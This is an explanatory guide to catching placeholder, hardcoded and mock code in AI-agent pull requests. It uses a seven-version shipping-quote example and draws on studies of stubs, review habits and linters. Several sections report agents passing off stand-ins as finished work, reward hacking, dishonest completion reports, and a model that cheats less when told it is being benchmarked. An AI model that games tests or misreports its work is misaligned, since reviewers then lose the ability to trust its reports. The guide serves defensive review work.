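# Detecting placeholder, hardcoded and mock code in AI-generated changes before merge

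## What counts as placeholder, hardcoded and mock code in a change

Placeholder code stands in for logic that nobody has written yet. A programmer who needs a function to exist before it works can give it the right name and inputs and have it return a fixed value, or connect it to an imitation of an outside service until the real one is ready. This is normal practice, but it becomes a problem when someone presents the stand-in as finished. AI coding agents, which are language models that can read a codebase, edit its files and run commands with little supervision, sometimes do this when asked for a working feature. The code they deliver has the feature's name and may even pass its tests, but it does not do the job.

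### How a change gets in

Most teams keep their code in a shared repository with a main version that nobody edits directly. A developer or an agent works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version, with a written description of what they do. Reviewers mostly read it as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed with a little of the surrounding code. If they are satisfied, somebody merges the pull request, and the changes become part of the program that customers will run.

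Before that, a server usually compiles the proposed code, scans its text for known bad patterns and runs the tests. The merge gate consists of the automated checks a change must pass and any human approval the team requires.

Many of those tests are unit tests. A unit test calls one small piece of the program, typically a single function, with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value. It therefore checks the function on only a few inputs. An agent can read the expected values in the test file while it writes the function, and often it wrote the tests as well.

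### Test doubles

Unit tests should be fast and give the same result every time, but a function that queries a bank, a database or a parcel carrier is slow and unpredictable. So the test replaces the real service with a test double, an object that stands in for it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) lists five kinds of test double, using terms from the testing author Gerard Meszaros.

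A dummy has no defined behaviour and only fills a position where the code needs something. A stub returns preset answers, so a stubbed carrier might return 9.99 for every parcel. Spies and mocks check how the function used the service. A spy records the calls so that the test can inspect them afterwards. A mock is set up in advance with the calls it should receive, and the test fails if those calls are not made. A fake is a simplified but working implementation, such as a carrier that computes prices from a small table in memory.

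Few people keep to these distinctions. Developers call all of these doubles "mocks", and Meszaros conceded that the terms are confusing. "Stub" is even more confusing because outside testing it also means a function with the right name and signature whose body does little or nothing. Doubles of any kind are legitimate in test files, but they are a problem in code that serves real customers. Agents often add them to tests. Among the test-changing commits that Hora and Robbes examined, 36% of agent commits added new doubles, compared with 26% of non-agent commits.

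### Where substitution begins

Substitution means delivering a stand-in where the task asked for working code. The stand-in may be a stub, a fixed value, a lookup table or a fake client. Some stand-ins are hardcoded outputs, which are results written into the source as literals when the program should have computed or fetched them. Disguised placeholders are the hardest to spot. They use their inputs and look like real logic but do not do what the task asked.

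An ordinary bug is different from placeholder, hardcoded or mock code, even when it does more damage. If a shipping function sends the carrier a weight in grams where the carrier expects kilograms, every quote will be wildly wrong, but the function still requests a live quote, and correcting one line fixes it. A function that just runs `return 9.99` can't be fixed that way, because the code to get a live quote hasn't been written. The distinction is less clear with a disguised placeholder, since a made-up price formula could pass for a crude first attempt. Reviewers can check where the answer comes from. If the task named a source (a live service, a database, a calculation over the inputs) and the code gets the answer from somewhere else, that is substitution, however close the numbers are.

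Code counts as placeholder, hardcoded or mock regardless of why the agent wrote it. The agent may have lacked network access or credentials for the service, or it may have stopped early, but the reviewer has the same code to assess in each case.

An openly declared stub also belongs in a different category. Teams often merge stubs so that one person can build the checkout page while another finishes the pricing. A stub is openly declared when the people deciding on the merge know about it. The pull request title "add the shipping interface, returns a fixed price for now" makes this clear. The same code is a substitution if the title describes live prices. A TODO comment in the diff only partly fixes this, because reviewers may miss it.

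### A shipping quote in seven versions

One small example can carry most of these distinctions. An online shop wants to show customers what delivery will cost. An agent opens a pull request with the description "quote shipping from the carrier's live rates", which adds a function `quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode)`. In its genuine form the code is very short:

```python
carrier = CarrierClient(key=os.environ.get("CARRIER_KEY"))

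def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    return carrier.get_rate(weight_kg, postcode)
```

The first line sets up a client, the object through which requests go out to the carrier, and gives it a key, the password-like string by which the carrier recognises the shop. Without a valid key the real client raises an error at the first request. The pull request also brings two tests, both for postcode 10115:

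```python
@patch("shipping.carrier")
def test_one_kilo(carrier):
    carrier.get_rate.return_value = 9.99
    assert quote_shipping(1, "10115") == 9.99

@patch("shipping.carrier")
def test_five_kilos(carrier):
    carrier.get_rate.return_value = 14.79
    assert quote_shipping(5, "10115") == 14.79
```

The `@patch` line replaces the real client with a test double during the test. The line two below it sets the double's return value, and the `assert` line compares the function's result with the expected price. Below are six incorrect versions of the function and the correct one.

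| Version | What the code does | 1 kg test | 5 kg test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returns 9.99, under a TODO comment | passes | fails |
| B | Returns 9.99, with no comment | passes | fails |
| C | Looks up the two tested inputs in a table; returns 9.99 for everything else | passes | passes |
| D | Computes 4.99 + 1.20 per kg, plus 3.80 if the postcode starts with 1; never calls the carrier | passes | passes |
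| E | Calls the carrier, but catches every possible error and returns 9.99 instead | passes | passes |
| F | Calls the carrier through a client that turns into a fake when no key is set | passes | passes |
| G | Calls the carrier and lets errors show | passes | passes |

The second test catches versions A and B, which would otherwise pass. But five versions pass both tests, and four of them are faulty. A gate based only on test results cannot distinguish those four from the genuine code.

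The formula in version D gives the expected price in both tests: 4.99 + 1.20 + 3.80 = 9.99 for 1 kg, and 4.99 + 6.00 + 3.80 = 14.79 for 5 kg. Many formulas fit two points, and this one looks like a tariff, with a base fee, a rate per kilo and a regional surcharge. The test double does not expose it because the tests check only the returned price, not whether the function called the carrier. In Meszaros's terms, this "mocked" carrier is a stub. If each test also required one call to `get_rate`, the double would be a mock in the strict sense, and versions A to D would all fail. The error handler in E and the fake client in F would still pass.

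The faults would affect customers differently. For a 20 kg parcel to Munich, postcode 80331, versions A, B and C charge 9.99, and someone in accounts will probably notice before long. The formula charges 28.99, which might be close to the true price for months, until the carrier changes its tariff. Version E quotes correctly as long as the carrier's service returns a price. If the service times out, the key expires or the carrier rejects a mistyped postcode, the shop quotes 9.99 with no sign of an error. Version F works correctly on any machine with a key, but on a server where nobody set one, every quote comes from the fake. Nearly all the code in E and F is real, and the substitution is in a path that a reviewer has little reason to run.

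### How often models leave stubs

The most direct count comes from a study of November 2026. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, took 166 sections from eleven public requirements documents, among them specifications for a police case-management system, a password manager and a web store. They had four open code models plan and write C++ functions for each section, once under a plain prompt and once under a prompt asking for secure, defensive code. The models produced 5,145 functions, and a script sorted each function body into one of five classes:

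- empty: the function has no body, or a body without a single statement
- output or trivial only: the body just prints something, returns a constant or declares variables
- placeholder: the wording gives the gap away, for example with "TODO", "simulate" or a remark about what a real implementation would do
- minimal: a handful of statements that run straight through, without branches or loops
- logic: the body branches or loops, or has three or more statements that do real work

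Functions with empty, trivial or placeholder bodies count as stubs. They made up 27.8% of functions under the plain prompt and 28.5% under the secure one. Most of the stubs were empty (18.2% of all functions). The models differed a good deal. OpenCoder, with 1.5 billion parameters, left stubs in 40.9% of its functions under the plain prompt and 49.2% under the secure one. The larger of two Qwen models wrote fewer empty bodies and more that were explicitly marked as placeholders, whose share rose from 4.8% to 9.9% when the prompt asked for security.

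These models are very small, with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They run on a laptop and are far weaker than anything behind a commercial coding agent. They also worked from the requirement text alone, with no existing codebase to fit into and no tests to run. Mahmud and colleagues think this partly explains the result, because requirements written for people leave out data structures and interfaces, and the models filled the gap with empty function bodies. After three of the models received compiler error messages and tried again over two rounds, the share of planned functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5% under the plain prompt. So 27.8% is a poor estimate of what a current agent leaves behind in a real repository, and is probably much too high.

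The script also over-counts stubs somewhat. Two annotators labelled 100 of the functions by hand without seeing the script's labels. Of the 60 that the script had marked as stubs, one annotator agreed on 65% and the other on 82%, which shows that careful people can disagree about what a stub is. These percentages can't be used to correct the script's stub rate, because the sample had twenty functions from each class and some classes are much more common than others.

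For a reviewer, the bigger limitation is that the five classes identify only crude stubs, so a count based on them leaves out disguised ones. Applied to the shipping function, they would mark A and B as stubs because both return a constant. The lookup table in C would be classed as minimal, and so would the genuine version G, which is a single call. The formula in D would count as logic, a class above the genuine version, because it branches on the postcode.

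A model can explain convincingly how a function should work and then write only a stub. In one example from the study, Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model was asked to validate the HTML content of a website. It first wrote out its reasoning, as the set-up required, describing how to parse the page and scan it for harmful content, and named two suitable libraries. The function body it then wrote compiles but contains only comments and `return true`. Such mismatches were common. Among functions that contained some code and whose reasoning mentioned a check, Mahmud and colleagues found no recognisable check in 66.5% under the plain prompt and 50.1% under the secure one.

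### What the laboratories report

The closest thing to a public count for the large models behind commercial agents is in system cards, the documents that laboratories publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran automated classifiers over episodes from the model's reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Two of the measures cover behavior close to substitution.

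The first is "successful cheating". An episode counts if the model tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and the attempt earned a reward. On a large family of agentic coding tasks, the rate was about 0.06%, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, at 20% or more of episodes for every model on the tasks they shared. An agent that copies expected prices from a test file in the repository has not gone outside the task's materials, so this figure would not include the lookup table in version C, however often agents wrote one.

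"Lying about its own work" is a closer match. It covers cases where the model's final report contradicts what the model did. A change description that claimed live rates for the formula in version D would be an example. On tasks shared with older models, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic built this classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is presumably higher.

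The same card also measures "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. The measure comes from an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which one model probes the model under test and another scores the transcript. Mythos 5.1 made such claims less often than its predecessors. The results are average scores, not rates, and Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparing models.

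A rate over all training episodes can also look reassuring because in many episodes there is nothing to hide. It is more useful to a reviewer to know what a model does once the work has gone wrong, and two earlier cards have figures on that. Digital Applied (2026) reports one set from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but about one summary in twenty is still dishonest in the situation where accuracy matters most. Mythos 5 also tended to present real bugs as design decisions, which is harder to catch than a flat denial.

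The other set concerns coding problems with no honest solution, where a model can pass the tests only by a trick. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's rate of such tricks at 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to cheat. Both rates were lower than any earlier model's. The summary also lists behaviour from ordinary use, including deleting failing tests and entering placeholder data into what looked like production systems.

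None of these figures isolates hardcoding, and OpenAI's published comparison is broader still. Its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison doesn't show how many of those flags involved stand-ins or unfinished work.

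The September card is also one model behind. Anthropic released the next pair on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a new card with separate sections on reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) and on impossible tasks. Unfinished work is still a problem, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for users who find that a turn ends before the work is done. Cheating seems to be falling, however. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

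An outside test from the same week as the release gives a reason to be careful with that trend. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model on honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut built in. Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs overall, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In one honeypot where it did cheat, it took the shortcut 34% of the time, but 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). If this result holds up, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test is weaker evidence than it used to be about ordinary work. The research took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also suggests that a model's explanation of its code could mislead a reviewer. Some of the runs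 that the grader had marked as cheating looked at first like the grader's mistakes, because the model's account of its solution was so plausible. But the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

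## Comparing what a change claims with what its code does

A reviewer starts with the request the agent received and the description it wrote for its pull request. The reviewer turns both into a list of claims, then finds the lines of code that fulfil each one.

### A checklist of claims

The reviewer splits both texts into claims small enough to match to specific code, then looks for that code in the diff and in existing functions that the diff calls. The reviewer marks any claim without matching code and asks about it before approving the change.

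The request matters more than the description, because an agent can describe a stand-in truthfully by claiming less than was requested. If the shop asked for live rates and the description says only "add shipping quotes", the formula in version D matches the description but doesn't provide live rates.

A claim often implies code that it doesn't mention. For example, "quote shipping from the carrier's live rates" implies a network request, because live rates exist only on the carrier's servers. The code must send credentials (here, the shop's key) with the request, extract (parse) the price from the reply, and handle the case where the request fails and no price comes back.

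| What "live rates" implies | Lines that fulfil it in version G | Where the other versions fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A request to the carrier for each quote | `carrier.get_rate(weight_kg, postcode)` and the network code inside `CarrierClient` | A, B, C and D never call the carrier; F calls a fake when no key is set |
| Credentials | `CarrierClient(key=os.environ.get("CARRIER_KEY"))` | F carries on without a key |
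| A price taken from the carrier's reply | The `return` line and the parsing code inside `CarrierClient` | A, B, C and D supply their own price; so does E when the call fails |
| A visible failure when no price comes back | None: the error passes to the code that asked for the quote | E replaces the error with 9.99; F hides a missing key |

Searching the diff for `CARRIER_KEY` is not enough to check the credentials row, because a line fulfils a claim only if the result depends on that line. Both tests replace an object called `shipping.carrier`, and Python's patching tool raises an error if no such object exists. Version D must therefore define a carrier too, most naturally with the same line as version G, so the search will find `CARRIER_KEY` even though version D's formula never uses the carrier.

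In the last row, even the genuine version has no line matching the claim. An unmatched claim therefore needs checking but may be harmless. Here the reviewer should open the checkout page and see what customers get when the quote fails.

Two of the rows lead to code in `CarrierClient`. If that class is from the carrier's own published library, a reviewer can usually trust its network code. If the pull request adds the class, the reviewer has to read it, because version F's `quote_shipping` function is identical to the genuine one and its fault is in `CarrierClient`.

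The procedure works best when the task names a source for the answer. Suppose the shop had asked for prices calculated from the carrier's published tariff. Version D would then have lines for every claim, but a reviewer would have to compare its 1.20 per kilo with the tariff to know whether those lines were right. Writing the list is also manual work, although a system called TestJack automates requirement checklists.

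### Which lines to read first

A reviewer can start from the statement that produces the claimed result and work backwards. The diff for version D shows the client and its key first, which suggests a live connection. A reader who starts from the `return` line instead finds three prices, a weight and a postcode, and can ask where the prices came from.

A case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why this order helps. The paper collects conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that it was wrong. In this case, the agent was asked to put a dropdown on a web page. It changed a form component, the build passed, and it reported that all changes were in place. But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and anyone who started from the page would have noticed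 that those still used plain text boxes.

A reviewer can next find the outside call and read the function it leads to. In another conversation, a server kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and told the user that the tables would now exist, but the routine discarded every SQL command it was given because each one began with a comment.

Error handlers and default arguments are worth reading slowly because they hold the values a program uses when something is missing, and tests seldom reach them. Version E's 9.99 is in an error handler. A default can also mislead when the relevant code never uses it. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100.

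A small diff with a large claim is another reason to look closer. Connecting to an outside service for the first time normally requires a client, some configuration and a decision about how to handle failures. If a diff contains none of these, either they already exist in the repository or nobody has written them. Version G is small and genuine, so size alone doesn't show that a change is fake, but a reviewer can find out by searching the repository for the client.

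Changes to tests need a separate reading to establish what code would pass them. The shipping tests check only the returned price, so they are no evidence for the word "live". It also helps to compare the numbers in the tests with those in the function. In versions A, B and C, the expected price, 9.99, appears in both.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches on a large scale. They took 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public GitHub repositories and gave each a similarity score between 0 and 1:

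s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type term checks whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type term compares the description's wording with the task's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". The file-type term has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence.

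A pull request scoring below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent. If the description mentions new tests but the diff touches no test file, the file-type term can fall to 0. That limits the total to 0.6, which is low enough to classify the pull request as highly inconsistent regardless of its other terms. If only the scope or task-type term is 0, the total can still reach 0.7.

Gong and colleagues chose the threshold using 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. On that sample, about three in four of the pull requests the detector flagged were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it missed almost half of the misaligned ones (recall 0.548). They also tried an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. It did far worse, flagging 60% of all pull requests with a precision of 0.083.

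The score marked 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. To find out what was wrong, annotators sorted 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches into eight types. In 45.4% of them the description claimed changes that nobody had implemented. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or boilerplate text. (Gong and colleagues call this last type "placeholder", but they mean the description, not the code.)

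Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The inconsistent ones that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The link between inconsistency and outcome held after adjusting for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Reviewers seem to notice bad descriptions and act on them.

Much of the gap comes from Copilot, though, which opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. Many were probably abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). For the other four agents, the acceptance rates work out at about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest.

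A score of this type cannot distinguish version D from version G. Both change one source file and one test file, with the same one-sentence description and the same "feature" label. Their file-type and task-type terms are therefore identical, and the scope term differs only because the formula takes a few more lines of code. The score doesn't depend on what the function returns. The 1.7% covers descriptions that don't match the file types, task type and scope of the change, so it misses disguised placeholders, whose descriptions do match. The breakdown into types has some of the same bias, because the score had flagged 374 of the 974 pull requests that the annotators examined.

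Comparing the description with other text by the same agent doesn't check the code itself. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, measured how closely pull request descriptions matched the messages on individual commits, the saved steps that make up a change. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. But an agent that writes "live rates" in both places scores well whether or not the code contacts a carrier. Agents did better than people at describing single commits (0.72 against 0.68), so commit messages are worth reading when listing the claims.

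Checking claims one at a time produces a much higher figure. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports, the messages in which an agent says what it has done, and compared each claim with the log of the agent's commands and their results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports, and three or more in 13.10%. These were reports to developers during a session, not pull request descriptions, and a single overconfident sentence was enough for a report to count. Even so, the gap between 37.24% and 1.7% suggests that a coarse score misses many false or unsupported claims.

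Of the 339 admitted errors that Yang and colleagues could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case that closely resembles the shipping tests, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a mock client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it with the real services.

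Admissions of failure seem to be more dependable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, checked final reports against the records of the work. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest spending review time on claims such as "done" and "verified".

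There is also some evidence that checking each claim separately works better than a general review. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work reports and logs and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 59.71% of them. When they had it identify each checkable claim and compare it with the evidence, guided by the error types they had catalogued, it found 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms. They tested a language model that had the agent's full log, which a pull request doesn't normally include, so people working from a diff may gain less.

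### How people review agent-written changes

A checklist only helps if somebody reads the code, and records of how often that happens are incomplete. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. AI agents alone reviewed 58.77% of the rest, which can include an agent reviewing its own code.

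People reviewed agent-written pull requests about as often as human-written ones. In repositories that had both, they took part in the review of 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's. Duma and colleagues also had no way to count cases where a maintainer read a change carefully and approved it without commenting.

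Their data are also fairly old. The agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and review habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of repositories over time and found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share was about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person to review the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. If review by that developer counts as independent, agents' work gets more independent review than people's; if not, it gets less.

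More reviews do not necessarily mean closer reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer and did so in ten months. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a large increase in broken code but weaker evidence about disguised placeholders, because they can go unnoticed for months.

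*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which suggests that AI-generated code takes more effort to review.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work showed more joy, sadness and neutrality than comments on people's work, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. In the one repository where they measured duplication, agents' code repeated existing functions considerably more than people's did. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. That may be right, but the classifier was trained on general English, and people may be less inclined to get angry with a machine.

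Asked directly, reviewers describe themselves as suspicious. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9% said they trusted agent-written pull requests less at the outset than human-written ones. The respondents also described different checks for the two:

| Stated practice | Human-written | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
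| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites part of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Blocks approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |

These answers are sensible for someone facing version D, whose tests pass, but they are self-reported. In a smaller survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-generated code, more often by reading it than by automated testing. Such figures are hard to reconcile with the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted, unless reviewers often read code carefully without leaving a comment.

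Experiments with planted defects are a better guide to what reviewers catch, although the available ones were designed to study related questions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, while calling the author senior raised them. The study measured ratings and numbers of comments, not bugs found. Still, some participants left no comments even on buggy code, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through.

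Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The label "AI" again had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Developers may therefore be more likely to accept disguised placeholders such as version D, which can have more visible logic than a real implementation.

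A team can test its own reviewers with a design like the one in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Participants had a coding agent write a function, and the researchers controlled whether the result contained a defect. In the "silent defect" condition, the code passed every visible check, so participants could find the fault only by reading carefully, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests. Version D would fit that condition. A team lead could put versions D and G in a practice pull request and see which reviewers ask where the price comes from.

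### Advice from GitHub and JetBrains

Two companies that make programming tools have published advice on reviewing agents' code, each starting from a different problem. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* is for a reviewer with ten minutes. The reviewer first checks the size and type of the change, then looks for anything that weakens the automated checks, such as deleted tests or lower coverage thresholds. Any such weakening should block the merge until someone justifies it. The reviewer then searches for duplicated helper functions, spends three minutes on the most important path through the code, from input to output, and uses the last two minutes to check security and ask for evidence.

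JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) is mainly about how review tools should work. It draws on design sessions with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals. A reviewer usually knows which parts of a colleague's work to worry about and can ask questions, whereas a language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. That makes it rational to read everything, which becomes impossible as changes grow. JetBrains therefore wants tools to show risk and confidence for each segment of a change, so that reviewers can decide where to focus.

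GitHub's advice is more usable for someone with a pull request open today, and tracing a path from input to output would expose version D within those three minutes. JetBrains better explains why a reviewer might trace the wrong path. In a change of two thousand lines, a tidy pricing formula doesn't look like the risky part. The claims checklist partly helps, because it directs reviewers to the promised behavior, however safe the code looks.

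For any significant change in logic, GitHub's final step has reviewers require a new test that fails on the old code. This is a good rule for bug fixes, because it shows that the test detects the bug, but it is weaker against substitution. `quote_shipping` didn't exist before the pull request, so every test of it fails on the old code, and Version D's two tests meet the requirement. To expose the formula, the tests would also have to check that `quote_shipping` calls `get_rate`.

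## Searching for comments and markers that admit unfinished work

Some stand-ins are labeled as unfinished. In version A of the shipping function, a TODO comment sits above `return 9.99`, and a text search over the added lines finds it in well under a second. This is the easiest automatic check to run because it needs no tests, running program or knowledge of the task, but it finds only the stand-ins that their author marked.

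### Three families of marker

Task tags are conventional words in comments. TODO marks work still to do, FIXME marks broken code, XXX marks code that works but needs attention, and HACK marks a temporary workaround.

Looser phrases in comments, such as "in a real implementation this would call the API", "for now" or "simulate the response", often appear next to stand-in code. The *Décalage* count relied on such wording for its placeholder class.

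The third family consists of language constructs that compile or load normally but stop the program with an error when execution reaches them. Python has `raise NotImplementedError`, Rust has `todo!()` and `unimplemented!()`, and Kotlin has `TODO()`.

Linters, which are programs that check source code against a list of rules, already cover much of this:

| Family | Existing rules | Default behaviour |
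|---|---|---|
| Task tags | Pylint `fixme` (Python) | On; looks for TODO, FIXME and XXX |
| | ESLint `no-warning-comments` (JavaScript) | Off; looks for the same three, at the start of a comment |
| | detekt `ForbiddenComment` (Kotlin) | On; looks for `TODO:`, `FIXME:` and `STOPSHIP:` |
| Phrases | ESLint `no-warning-comments` with a custom list | No phrases until the team adds them |
| Failing constructs | Clippy `todo` and `unimplemented` (Rust) | Off |
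| | detekt `NotImplementedDeclaration` (Kotlin) | Off |

By default, none of the three tag rules flags HACK, and detekt requires a colon after the tag, so it misses `// TODO call the carrier`. To find "for now" in the middle of a comment, a team using ESLint has to add the phrase to the rule's `terms` and set its `location` to "anywhere".

Python's `NotImplementedError` can mark unfinished code, but base classes also often raise it in methods that subclasses are supposed to implement. Pylint treats such methods as abstract, not as unfinished. A text search will find every case, but someone has to separate the base classes from the stubs.

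Tags cause false positives too. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) used DebtHunter, a trained detector, on the Java project Dubbo and found ten false positives in comments about configuration. One of these comments mentioned `dubbo.applications.xxx`, where `xxx` stands for a name that the user fills in.

### Searching only the new lines

An old codebase may contain thousands of TODO comments that have nothing to do with the pull request. A gate that fails on all of them is one that people soon switch off, so it should look only at what the change adds. For a Python project, three commands are enough:

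```sh
git diff -U0 origin/main...HEAD -- '*.py' |
  grep -E '^\+[^+]' |
  grep -iE '\b(todo|fixme|xxx|hack)\b|in a real|for now|simulat|NotImplementedError'
```

The first lists the changed lines without the surrounding lines, the second keeps only the added ones, and the third prints those that contain a marker. It prints the TODO line for version A and nothing for version B.

Some linters have this restriction built in. In golangci-lint, which bundles many Go checkers, a team can enable the tag checker `godox` and pass `--new-from-rev=origin/main` to see only issues introduced since that revision.

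Linters without such an option have to be run twice and the results compared. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, did this for 302,579 commits by AI coding tools. They ran the linters on each changed file before and after the commit and matched issues that had the same rule and message at about the same place. They counted an unmatched issue as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed. The matching matters because inserting ten lines at the top of a file moves every old issue down by ten lines.

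A search of added lines can also miss a placeholder that was already in the code. Suppose the shop had openly merged version A last month, and the agent's task was to replace it with live rates. If the agent deletes the TODO comment but leaves `return 9.99`, the diff adds nothing for the search to find. It is therefore worth searching the removed lines too, and checking which new code does the work each deleted marker described.

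### Self-admitted technical debt and the MAT method

Software researchers have studied comments like these for more than a decade under the name self-admitted technical debt. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later, and it is self-admitted when a comment acknowledges the shortcut. The category is wider than placeholders, since it includes complaints about ugly code that works.

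The first detector was a list of 62 phrases, such as "give up" and "get rid of this", which Potdar and Shihab compiled after reading 101,762 comments. Later researchers trained classifiers on labelled examples. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *MAT*, then tried something much simpler, a search for the four task tags. Their method has two stages, preprocessing (the first two steps below) and fuzzy matching:

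1. Split the comment into words and keep only the letters, so that "TODO:" becomes "TODO".
2. Reduce each word to its basic form, so that "hacks" becomes "hack".
3. Compare each word with TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK. A word matches if it begins or ends with a tag, which catches slips such as "pleasefixme".
4. Classify the comment as self-admitted debt if at least one word matches.

They tested the method on ten Java projects with 37,056 labelled comments, of which 2,812 admitted technical debt. In the table, precision is the share of flagged comments that admitted debt, recall is the share of admissions that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

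| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| Maximum-entropy text classifier | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Text mining, with a vote among classifiers | 0.761 | 0.655 | 0.696 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| MAT (four tags) | 0.888 | 0.650 | 0.722 |

Searching for four words, with no training, gave the best precision and the second-best F1. Only the neural network found clearly more of the admissions. Fuzzy matching raised recall only from 0.643 to 0.650, so an ordinary whole-word search does nearly as well. A whole-word search also avoids false matches on words that end in a tag, such as "metodo" (method) in Spanish comments, although it still matches the Spanish word "todo" (all).

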